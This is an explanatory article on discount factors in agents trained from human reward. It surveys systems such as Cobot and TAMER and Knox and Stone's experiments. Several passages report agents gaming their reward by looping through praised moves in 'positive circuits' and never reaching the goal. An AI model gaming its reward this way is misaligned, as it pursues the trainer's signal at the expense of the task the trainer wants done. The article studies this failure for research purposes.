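# Why agents that learn from human reward use low discount factors

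## Reward from a person and what the discount factor does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number. A programmer usually writes a rule that computes it, for instance from the score of a game, but it can also come from a person, the trainer, who watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. This lets people who cannot program teach the agent a task, and it also helps when nobody knows how to write the rule.

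An agent that learns from reward needs a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent multiplies a future reward by γ once for each step until the reward arrives. Designers rarely set γ below 0.9 when they write the reward themselves, but they have mostly chosen lower values, sometimes 0, for agents that learn from a human trainer.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had people train a simulated robot in a grid-world maze of 30 squares. The robot moves one square up, down, left or right about every 800 milliseconds, and the trainer teaches it to reach a goal square at least 19 moves away. The trainer presses one key to send +1 and another to send −1. Knox and Stone told trainers that pressing faster meant stronger feedback, but did not tell them the keys' numerical values. Because people take a moment to react, the program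 spreads each key press over the last few moves instead of crediting only the latest.

The robot's square is the state, and the move it makes there is the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The trainer presses keys to send the robot numbers, positive for approval and negative for disapproval, and these numbers are the human reward.

### Return and the discount factor

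The agent looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the discounted sum of the reward still to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. At γ = 0, every term but the first is zero, so the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. This kind of learning is short-sighted, or myopic. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same no matter how far in the future it is. Learning with γ near 1 is far-sighted.

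Suppose the robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, the trainer gives +1 immediately and nothing afterwards. If it goes right, the trainer gives nothing at first and +3 four steps later. With a discount factor of γ, the left branch is worth 1 and the right branch is worth 3γ⁴. Given the same rewards, the robot goes left at γ = 0.7, where the right branch is worth 0.72, but goes right at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 1.97. The two branches are worth the same when γ is about 0.76.

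Raising γ can switch an agent's choice and then switch it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.1 goes left because it discounts the 50 to 5, and an agent with γ = 0.9 also goes left because the later loss counts almost as much as the gain.

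The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, is a common summary of how far ahead an agent looks. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it is also the discounted return of an agent that gets +1 at every step forever. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but with less weight the further away they are. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its face value.

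| γ | Weight of a reward four steps ahead | Effective horizon in steps | With steps of 800 ms | With steps of 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 s | 0.005 s |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 3.3 | 2.7 s | 0.017 s |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 10 | 8 s | 0.05 s |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 100 | 80 s | 0.5 s |

### From steps to seconds

As the last two columns show, a discount factor means little unless one knows how long a step lasts. The effective horizon in seconds is the number of steps multiplied by the length of a step. The 5-millisecond column matches an early system that learned from a trainer and used γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone point out that in this system a reward one second ahead, 200 steps away, has a weight of only about 0.134. The system is less far-sighted than its discount factor suggests. In the grid world, where a step is 160 times as long, a discount factor of about 0.20 (0.99^160) would discount equally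 fast.

Some researchers quote a half-life instead, the delay after which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. It equals the step length times ln 0.5 / ln γ, which is about 0.69 of the effective horizon when γ is near one. OpenAI (2018) reported that γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997 during the training of OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2. These values are nearly the same, but at the game's step of 0.133 seconds they give half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes.

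One can also start from the horizon and work back to γ. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, trained controllers for a simulated engine and varied the time Δt between decisions. They fixed the horizon T at 10 units of simulated time and set γ = 1 − Δt/T. As Δt went from 0.25 to 8 units, γ fell from 0.975 to 0.2, although the agents looked equally far ahead in physical time. Their controllers trained better this way than with a single γ for all step lengths. (The formula breaks down once a step is longer than the horizon. Raising γ to a power, as above, always works.)

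### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

An episodic task ends at a goal or failure state, and reward from the next episode doesn't count towards the return of earlier actions. A continuing task has no end, so reward received after reaching the goal also counts, discounted by γ, towards the return of everything the agent did before. The two kinds of task can differ only in how reward is summed. In the continuing version of their maze, Knox and Stone put the robot back at the start when it reaches the goal and keep adding up the reward.

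*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes the usual convention as γ = 1 for episodic tasks and a fixed γ below 1 for continuing ones. Continuing tasks need γ below 1 so that returns stay finite and can be compared. At γ = 1, an agent that gets +1 at every step forever and one that gets +2 both have infinite returns. At γ = 0.9, their returns are 10 and 20.

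In practice, many designers discount episodic tasks too. One reason is to encourage the agent to finish quickly, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If the only reward is +1 at the goal, an agent with γ = 1 receives the same +1 whether it takes 19 moves or 1,900. With γ = 0.99, the shortest path through a maze like Knox and Stone's is worth 0.83, while a path of 50 moves is worth 0.61.

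Whether a task ends also determines whether adding a constant to every reward can change how policies rank. In a continuing task with γ below 1, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 1/(1−γ), so their ranking doesn't change. In an episodic task, the same change adds more to longer episodes unless γ is 0, so a far-sighted agent has a reason to delay the end.

### Why designers who write the reward choose values near one

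Researchers who set the discount factor just under one do so mostly because they do not want to discount at all. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) observe in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* that the real objective is often a plain sum, such as the total score in a game. The discount factor is then a parameter tuned to make learning easier, and a value just under one distorts the objective least.

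In some engineering problems, a discount factor γ below one is the probability that a process survives each step. If the process has a chance of 1−γ of breaking down at every step, the chance that it is still running after k steps is γᵏ, which is also the weight that discounting puts on a reward k steps away. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates γ for a plant with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That is 175,200 steps, so γ is about 0.999998.

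Low values of γ also cause trouble when reward is rare. van Seijen and colleagues tested this on a chain of 50 states with reward only at the two ends. An agent that stored a separate value for every state did well at any γ. When the agent had to generalise across neighbouring states, as any agent in a large problem must, its final performance fell sharply below some threshold value of γ. They attribute this to the difference between a good and a bad action, which is vastly larger near the reward than far from it, so one approximation has to fit both. Multiplying all rewards by 100 hardly helped, so the tiny size of the numbers does not seem to be the main cause, even though at γ = 0.5 a reward of 1 fifty steps away is worth less than a trillionth. These results suggest using a higher γ when reward is distant or scarce, which agrees with what Samiei and colleagues found. Their agents collected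 rewards scattered around two centres in a grid, and the best γ rose from 0.938 to 0.969 as the rewards spread out. It rose again when there were fewer rewards.

Longer horizons also helped in a large-scale system. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the full technical account of OpenAI Five, the developers took an agent with a horizon of about three minutes and kept training it with longer ones. Its win rate rose up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank.

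Designers keep the discount factor below one because higher values make learning harder. Holme and colleagues note that with a longer horizon, more actions could be responsible for each reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), in which an agent adjusts the settings of another algorithm while it runs, starts from a default of 0.99 and finds that higher values cover long tasks better but make learning less stable. Designers therefore search a narrow range, which for the maze tasks in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995. On one large maze, the success rates were 65.9%, 87.0% and 50.8% respectively, but a second setting changed along with γ, so the discount factor may not explain all of the difference.

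There are good reasons for this habit, but it has exceptions. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that search for solar-cell materials and are rewarded for the gain in predicted efficiency over the current candidate. Three different algorithms stayed near the level of random choice with γ = 0.99, and performance improved with γ = 0. The paper suggests, but does not claim to have proved, that this is because a good pick now leaves less to gain on the next step. At a high γ the two effects would nearly cancel, and the part of the raw learning signal that depends on the action would be multiplied by 1−γ, here 0.01. Van Seijen and colleagues built small tasks in which the best γ was high, low or in between, and concluded that it can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

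### The learning objective and the trainer's aim

Comparing discount factors requires a standard other than the return, because changing γ changes the return itself. The agent's learning objective is the quantity it maximises. Its task performance is how well it does what people want, which has to be measured separately from the reward. In the maze, the measure is the number of moves to the goal. Van Seijen and colleagues define the gap between the two as the task performance of the policy that is best at the task minus that of the policy that is best by the learning objective. Better learning cannot close this gap, because an agent may maximise its objective perfectly and still do the task badly.

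The distinction is easy to overlook even when no trainer is involved. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) notes that researchers usually train Atari agents on discounted reward but score them on the undiscounted total, and asks that papers report the two discount factors separately.

The problem is harder when a person gives the reward. Knox and Stone imagine someone who teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every move in her direction and withholding reward otherwise. At γ = 0 this works well, since the robot takes the rewarded move in each square. At γ = 1 the robot counts all the future reward it could collect, and if the task ends when it reaches her, so does the reward. It may collect more by repeating a loop of rewarded moves, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. A designer who had written this reward would see the fault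 and change it, perhaps to −1 for every move and 0 for the one that reaches the goal, so that the shortest path is best even at γ = 1.

The designer does not control that remedy when the reward comes from a person. Designers can instruct trainers, and Knox and Stone grant that people adapt somewhat to the program they are teaching. But they want an interface in which people give reward in their own way, so they conclude that the designer should fit the discounting to the reward rather than expect trainers to do it. The fit may not be perfect. Pitis says nobody has established that a fixed discount factor suits human preferences in general, and gives the example of a walker choosing among three paths along a cliff. The walker's preferences seem reasonable, but no fixed γ below 1 can reproduce them in a model with one state per path.

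The designer still controls γ and can decide whether the agent treats the task as ending. The value of γ that makes the agent do what the trainer wants depends on how people press the keys.

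## 2001 to 2011: the first systems and the discount factors they used

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone listed the discount factors of seven systems that learned from human reward. The earliest was Cobot, a program that chatted with people online. Their own method, TAMER, used the lowest value, γ = 0. The systems' tasks had little in common, and some of the designers never published the value they used.

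### Cobot

Cobot was a program that joined LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met in shared rooms to talk, as a user. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot* (2001), had it choose one of nine actions every few minutes. For example, it could stay silent, bring up a topic, remark on how quiet the room was, introduce two people, or start a "roll call", a game in which everyone who shares a feeling signs up to it. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it, and it treated gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker signals. Cobot credited each signal to its latest action and passed a share back to earlier actions. The discount factor sets how quickly that share shrinks for actions further back.

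Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was present. In five months it took 63,123 actions, and 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. Most users gave too little feedback for Cobot to detect a clear preference, and its policies for them stayed close to random. A few users kept giving feedback, and the most active, User M, did so on 594 actions. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for User M eventually chose a roll call 99% of the time.

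Isbell and colleagues did not give Cobot's discount factor in 2001, but Knox and Stone learned by email that it was 0.7. Cobot's success with User M is weak evidence for that value, because User M liked roll calls almost regardless of what else was happening. If Cobot's current action doesn't affect its later reward, future reward adds the same amount to every action's return, so the best action is the same at every γ. The discount factor could have mattered more with User O, who disliked repeated roll calls, because one roll call could lower the reward for the next.

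Isbell and colleagues also found that average reward fell as Cobot learned. They attributed this to changing tastes and to satisfied users who stopped giving feedback. For example, User M gave less feedback over time even though Cobot was doing what User M wanted. The amount of reward was therefore a poor measure of task performance.

### Kitchens, robots and an artificial arm

Thomaz and Breazeal built a virtual kitchen in which a trainer teaches a simulated robot to bake a cake. The trainer clicks and drags the mouse to give a reward between −1 and +1, and can also click on an object to direct the robot's attention to it. The robot learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

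Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the action led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in s′. The learning rate, α, scales each correction. Thomaz and Breazeal used γ = 0.75, and their r was the trainer's signal plus a reward from the simulated kitchen.

Suay and Chernova moved this method to a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which learned to photograph objects on a table, pick them up and drop them into one of two cups. All the reward came from the trainer. They kept γ at 0.75, set the learning rate to 0.3 and started each action's value estimate at 0.5. If the trainer gives +1 for an untried action that leads to a state the robot has never seen, the action's estimate moves towards 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.375 and rises from 0.5 to about 0.76. At γ = 0, it would move towards 1 and reach 0.65.

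In two other systems the trainer spoke to the robot. Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) had users demonstrate a task by voice and then comment while the robot practised it. León, Morales and colleagues (2011), in *Teaching a Robot to Perform Tasks*, recorded a person's movements with a motion-sensing camera and let the user change the reward function with voice commands while a robot arm learned. Both systems added the spoken feedback to a reward function the designers had written. Both used γ = 0.9, as Morales, a co-author of both papers, told Knox and Stone.

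Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues used the highest discount factor, γ = 0.99, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They trained a controller that moves a simulated artificial arm in response to electrical signals from muscles. A person rewarded the controller only occasionally.

TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2008) is at the other extreme. Knox and Stone first tried it on the video game Tetris and later on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top of a hill.

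| System | Task | Trainer's signal | Does the task end? | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot (Isbell and colleagues) | Choosing remarks in a chat world | Typed commands and gestures from many users | No | 0.7 |
| Thomaz and Breazeal | Baking a cake in a virtual kitchen | Mouse, plus a coded reward | Yes | 0.75 |
| TAMER (Knox and Stone) | Tetris and mountain car | Positive or negative reward | Yes | 0 |
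| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues | Robot tasks | Voice, plus a coded reward | Yes | 0.9 |
| Suay and Chernova | Sorting objects with a humanoid robot | Mouse | No | 0.75 |
| León and colleagues | Robot arm tasks | Voice, plus a coded reward | No | 0.9 |
| Pilarski and colleagues | Controlling a simulated artificial arm | Occasional reward | No | 0.99 |

Knox and Stone concluded that all earlier work had discounted human reward more severely than is usual. Four of the seven values are clearly below the range that designers use for rewards they write themselves. But the two values of 0.9 are at the bottom of that range, and 0.99 is inside it unless one accounts for the length of a step.

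The discount factors on the list were also not all chosen independently. Suay and Chernova set out to reproduce Thomaz and Breazeal's method, so they probably reused its discount factor. The voice systems share an author and a discount factor, and Stone worked on both Cobot and TAMER. In three of the systems, the discount factor also had to suit a coded reward. The list is therefore only weak evidence that something about human reward favours a lower γ.

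### How far ahead the systems looked

The prosthesis controller used γ = 0.99 with 5-millisecond steps, so the weight of a future reward halved every 0.34 seconds and was only 0.134 at one second. Discounting at the same rate per second in mountain car, where a step lasts about 0.15 seconds, would require γ = 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. This is almost the same as Thomaz and Breazeal's value, although their steps had a different length.

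A horizon this short is barely longer than a person's reaction time. If the trainer reacts to a movement of the arm 0.3 seconds later, the controller has taken 60 more steps, and the reward's weight for that movement is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. At γ = 0, with no other correction for the delay, the controller would credit the reward to whatever the arm did in the last 5 milliseconds, which the trainer had not had time to see. So the discount factor of 0.99 may have served partly to connect each reward with the right movement, and it doesn't necessarily mean that Pilarski and colleagues wanted the controller to plan ahead.

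Cobot acted about once every three and a half minutes on average, so its effective horizon of 3.3 steps lasted nearly 12 minutes. The prosthesis controller had a higher discount factor, but its effective horizon was half a second, less than a thousandth of Cobot's.

How short-sighted a discount factor is in practice depends on how often the trainer gives reward, as well as on the length of a step. Cobot got feedback on one action in twenty. If that feedback had come at regular intervals, the next reward would have had a weight of 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008. It surely came in bursts, since people train a program when they feel like it, so the weight was often higher. Still, much of the time, Cobot's future rewards were so distant that they had almost no weight.

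### How TAMER learns

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the version that can handle fast tasks. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for reward and another for punishment. The agent ignores the game's own score.

When the trainer presses a key, TAMER has to work out which action the trainer was responding to. In Tetris this is easy, because the agent places less than one piece a second. In mountain car, the agent may take several more actions before the trainer reacts. TAMER therefore gives each recent action a share of the key press, equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. The probabilities come from an assumption about reaction times. For the maze in their 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone assumed that the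 reaction time was equally likely to be anything from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds.

Suppose each action lasts 0.1 seconds and the trainer presses a key just as an action ends. That action gets no share, because it began only 0.1 seconds earlier and nobody reacts that fast. The action before it ran from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds before the key press. Only 0.05 seconds of it lies inside the 0.25-second window of possible delays, so its share is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The two actions before that lie entirely inside the window, so each gets a share of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. Earlier actions get no share.

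TAMER then corrects its human reward model, the function that predicts the trainer's reward for an action in a state. It averages the model's predictions for the recent actions, weighted by their shares, and subtracts this average from the trainer's actual reward to get the error. If the model predicts 0 for all three actions in the example and the trainer gives +1, the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a separate entry in the model for each action, the predictions rise by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.08.

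A real task has too many states to store a separate entry for each, so the model is a weighted sum of features. This lets feedback given in one state apply to similar states. In Tetris, the features describe how placing a piece would change the board. If the trainer gives no feedback, the 2009 algorithm does not update the model, because the trainer may have looked away or already be satisfied.

The agent takes the available action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone found that it did not also need to try random actions. If the agent keeps making a bad move, the trainer keeps punishing it until the prediction for that move drops below the prediction for another, which the agent then tries. This works only if the trainer knows that a better move exists.

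The shares and the discount factor deal with different delays. The shares correct for the time a person takes to press a key, so TAMER still learns from a key press that comes a little late. Because it uses γ = 0, TAMER does not count the reward it could earn from later actions.

### Why γ = 0 leaves a supervised learning problem

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer, called a label, such as photographs of animals paired with the animals' names. Reinforcement learning is usually harder because a reward doesn't show which of the agent's earlier actions earned it.

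At γ = 0 this difference largely disappears. The return shrinks to its first term, r₀, so the value of an action is simply the reward that the trainer is likely to give for it. The human reward model already predicts this number, so the agent doesn't need to learn a separate set of values. One can see the same thing in the Q-learning formula, where setting γ to 0 removes the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − Q(s, a)]

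With γ = 0, the Q-learning update moves the estimate towards the trainer's reward, as TAMER's correction does when it credits the whole reward to a single action. This resembles supervised learning, with each action as an example and the trainer's reward as its label. With a higher γ, the update target also includes γ max Q(s′, a′), which is itself an estimate. That estimate is wrong early in training and changes as the agent learns, so the agent has to keep revising old values.

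If a trainer gives reward only for the last of the 19 moves through Knox and Stone's maze, plain Q-learning carries the value of that reward back by about one move per attempt, so the agent needs around 19 attempts before the first move benefits. TAMER doesn't need to carry value back or plan several moves ahead. Its designers can also use the many existing methods for supervised learning, including tools that select features automatically.

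Because TAMER uses γ = 0, it relies more on the trainer. It learns nothing about the first 18 moves from praise for the 19th, so the trainer has to judge moves along the way. Knox and Stone add that with this setting the reward model can capture a policy but not the goal behind it. If something blocks the usual path, the agent can't work out from the model that another route would reach the same goal.

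The problem also differs from ordinary supervised learning because the agent's own choices determine which situations the trainer judges, and the labels change over time. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so a move praised in the first game might earn nothing in the third. They therefore recommended learning methods that update the model after each new signal and give recent signals more weight.

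### The reasons the designers gave

Suay and Chernova set a discount factor and a learning rate but did not explain their choice of discount factor. Knox and Stone got the values for Cobot and the two voice systems only by email. For their own system, TAMER, they gave a reason from the start, writing in 2008 that the agent should maximise immediate reward because the trainer already takes the long-term effects of each action into account.

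In Tetris, for example, a good player can see that a piece will leave a hole and make rows harder to clear ten moves later. If the trainer punishes the move for that reason, the punishment already accounts for the future damage. An agent with a high γ would count some of that damage again when later moves on the same board earned less reward.

The argument depends on the trainer seeing the consequences in time. It is weaker where a trainer judges moves by how they look, or cannot tell a good one until much later. Knox and Stone acknowledged part of this in 2009 by leaving for future work tasks in which the agent's behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late. Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), treats the matter more generally, presenting TAMER as one way to find an objective that, when the agent maximises it, generally leads to the behaviour the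 trainer wants.

TAMER worked well with γ = 0. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The best rival method in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared about 5 at that stage and took 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. In mountain car, agents trained by 19 people did better over 20 attempts than two versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although one version caught up after about five attempts. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program.

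None of this isolates the effect of the discount factor. The rival programs learned from the game's score without a trainer, so TAMER's early advantage may have come from the trainers' knowledge of the game. Testing the discount factor requires giving trainers the same task and interface and changing only γ, which Knox and Stone first did in 2012. In 2009, they had thought that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm might well be able to use human reward, but that the extra computation would be unnecessary because the trainer's reward already defined a policy.

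## 2012: the pattern is noticed and tested

The pattern of low discount factors went unnoticed until Knox and Stone collected examples for a paper they presented in Paris in September 2012. Their explanation was that trainers give more reward than punishment, even to agents that perform badly, so an agent that counts distant reward can collect more by going round in circles than by finishing its task. A low discount factor removes this incentive because the agent no longer counts the distant reward.

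They asked which discount factor gives the best task performance once the agent has found the policy with the highest return, regardless of how fast the agent learns.

### Trainers give more reward than punishment

The first evidence came from the virtual kitchen in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), where 18 people taught the simulated robot to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. The researchers at first attributed this to the robot's progress, since a robot that does more things right earns more praise. But most trainers (16 of the 18, by Knox and Stone's count) were already giving mainly positive rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot behaved correctly.

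Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and some trainers said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or people may give up on punishment because it seems to have no effect, since a Q-learning robot often doesn't visibly react to a single negative reward.

The study also found that people praised the robot for things it had not done yet. Trainers could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues interpreted these rewards as hints to pick the object up. The learning algorithm could not apply rewards to future actions, so it credited them to whatever the robot had just done, even if that action was useless.

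Knox and Stone then went back to data from people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on mountain car. They added up each trainer's positive and negative reward separately, and the positive total was larger for 45 of the 46. The remaining trainer, on mountain car, gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines a game, and some averaged less than one line, yet all eight trainers gave more reward than punishment.

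More recent work also suggests that people give more positive than negative feedback. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recorded clips of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target area. Half the clips showed clear failures. People still gave 1.71 times as much positive as negative feedback on average, and 2.65 times as much when the robot had a cuter face, although the difference between the faces could be due to chance in so small a group (p = 0.061). The recorded robot could not improve in response to feedback, so learning doesn't explain the surplus. However, people could press keys throughout a clip and may have praised the good parts of a failed attempt. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the tendency as an established bias of human feedback,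 called "asymmetry bias".

Every agent behind the 2006 and 2012 figures had a discount factor of 0 or 0.75, so the figures show only how people reward fairly short-sighted agents. The maze experiment later showed that people reward far-sighted agents differently.

### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

If a trainer rewards only moves towards the goal, the robot in the maze can step back and forth between two squares forever, earning +1 on every second move, an average of 0.5 per move. Most tasks allow many such positive circuits. In the maze, a single move can be a positive circuit, because the robot stays where it is when it walks into a wall.

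A loop that earns c on every move has the return

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ)

The formula holds because multiplying the sum by γ gives the same series without its first term, so the sum minus γ times the sum is c. In an episodic task, the agent receives the goal's reward, G, only once. An agent that is next to the goal but could enter the loop instead therefore goes to the goal only if G is greater than c/(1−γ).

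| γ | Reward needed at the goal if the loop earns 0.1 per move | If the loop earns 0.5 | If the loop earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At γ = 1, no finite reward at the goal is enough, however small the loop's earnings. (The 2012 paper misprints the 50 as 100, and the Knox and Stone article of 2014 corrects it.)

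These thresholds don't depend on how far away the goal is, provided that the trainer gives as much reward per step on the way there as in the loop. An agent that walks to the goal has then received as much reward on arrival as one that circled for the same time, and it still faces the same choice between G and c/(1−γ). If the way to the goal brings more reward than the loop, a far-sighted agent goes most of the way and stops short. With the trainer described above, who gives +1 for each step forward, the robot would walk up to the goal and then shuttle back and forth in front of it.

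To get the agent across the last square at γ = 0.9, the trainer would have to press the reward key about five times for that one move, which is possible. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to press it about 50 times for a move that lasts 0.8 seconds.

A low discount factor avoids this only if the trainer also rewards moves along the way. Suppose the robot receives 0.5 for each move in the loop and nothing for the first 18 of the 19 moves to the goal. At γ = 0.9, the reward at the goal has to exceed 33 for the robot to choose the goal over the loop from the start. At γ = 0.7 it has to exceed 1,000, and at γ = 0 no reward at the goal is large enough. So Knox and Stone's case for short-sighted learning relies on trainers commenting on behaviour as it happens, which they mostly seem to do.

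Designers had met positive circuits before, in rewards they wrote themselves. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recalls a simulated bicycle from 1998 that its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded for riding towards a goal. It rode in circles instead. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced such faults to extra rewards that don't come from a potential, a number Φ assigned to each state, such as a measure of its closeness to the goal. If the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then no cycle can yield a net benefit (Wiewiora, 2003). At γ = 1, for example, the agent loses by going back whatever it gained by coming closer. Designers still rely on this. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, rewards only the net progress of an agent that works with images.

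A trainer could do the same by punishing every step back as much as they reward every step forward. People who give more than two rewards for each punishment, as in the kitchen, are unlikely to balance the two this precisely. As far as they knew, Knox and Stone were the first to connect the old problem with human reward and with tasks that end.

The explanation covers only some of the earlier systems. An agent can earn more reward by circling than by reaching the goal because reward stops at the goal, and Knox and Stone say their argument applies only to episodic tasks. But four of the seven earlier systems, including Cobot and the prosthesis controller, treated their task as continuing. TAMER's Tetris games did end, but in failure, so an agent that tries to keep the game going is doing what the trainer wants. Nobody had noticed the problem when these systems were designed, so it could explain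 why low discount factors worked, but it cannot have been the designers' reason for choosing them.

### Mountain car with recorded trainers

Knox and Stone tested discount factors in mountain car without new trainers, using the records of 19 people who had taught TAMER agents to drive the car. They fitted a human reward model to each person's key presses, froze the models, and let a program learn from each one at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. The program learned values by trial and error and also searched up to three steps ahead. It made 4,000 attempts for each combination of model and discount factor. An attempt ended at the goal or after 400 steps, and its score was minus the number of steps.

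Scores were best at low discount factors and got worse as γ rose. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score over the last 500 attempts, which means that the car never reached the goal. The same happened with 18 of the 19 models at γ = 0.99.

The predicted human reward rose at the same time. With all 19 models, the car collected more of it per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. With 16 of the models, every discount factor that led to complete failure also brought in more reward than any that did not. In the other three, the exceptions were 15% or less. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit of positions and speeds until time ran out.

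These agents had learned the behaviour their objective called for. At γ = 1 they typically drove well at first, for a period that varied by model, then quickly dropped to the worst score and stayed there. An agent that merely struggled to learn would have started badly. The decline fits an agent that first learns the praised behaviour and later discovers that it can keep collecting praise by never reaching the goal.

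Mountain car may be especially prone to this because a good trainer would praise the car for rocking back and forth, which rewards a loop.

The experiment's strength is that it changed only the discount factor and kept the reward the same. Its main weakness is that the trainers had been teaching an agent with γ = 0. Knox and Stone strongly suspect that trainers adjust to the agent they are teaching, and that people who teach a short-sighted agent give more reward for what it has just done. Someone teaching a far-sighted agent might have learned to give less of this reward.

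A frozen model also keeps predicting praise for the 400th step of a circuit, long after a real person would have lost patience. For discount factors between 0 and 1, Knox and Stone warn that a different learning algorithm might have found policies with a higher return. This matters little at γ = 1, because once there is a circuit with positive total reward, circling forever is among the best policies whatever the algorithm.

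### The maze with live trainers

The second experiment let people train the agent at the discount factor under test. For this Knox and Stone built the method they later named VI-TAMER, which learns a human reward model as TAMER does but chooses moves by value iteration, a standard planning method. The program keeps a value V for every square and updates it again and again:

V(s) ← max [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

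R(s, a) is the reward the model predicts for move a in square s, s′ is the square the move leads to, and max takes the highest value among the four moves. The robot then makes the move with the highest R(s, a) + γV(s′). At γ = 0 the second term vanishes and the method is the same as TAMER. Because the program knows the maze, it can update all 30 squares every 20 milliseconds, about 40 times per move. Knox and Stone say that the robot's behaviour therefore lags only a few moves behind any change in the reward model, so differences between groups should come from the discount factor rather than slow learning.

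They recruited trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each one to one of five discount factors. The trainers watched a video, steered the robot for a while and had a practice session. Their instructions were to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible", and they decided for themselves what to reward. The real session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times, which takes at least 95 moves, or had made 300 moves, which takes about four minutes.

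Knox and Stone recruited 50 people, ten per group, and kept 42. They dropped three for giving almost no feedback and the other five because of mistyped codes or faulty records.

| γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the goal all five times | Reward models with a positive circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 1 to 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

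Knox and Stone published the success rates as a bar chart, without the counts. Four of the counts in the table follow from their significance tests. They reported no test for γ = 0.99, but they wrote that success declined steadily as γ rose, which leaves a count of 1 to 3.

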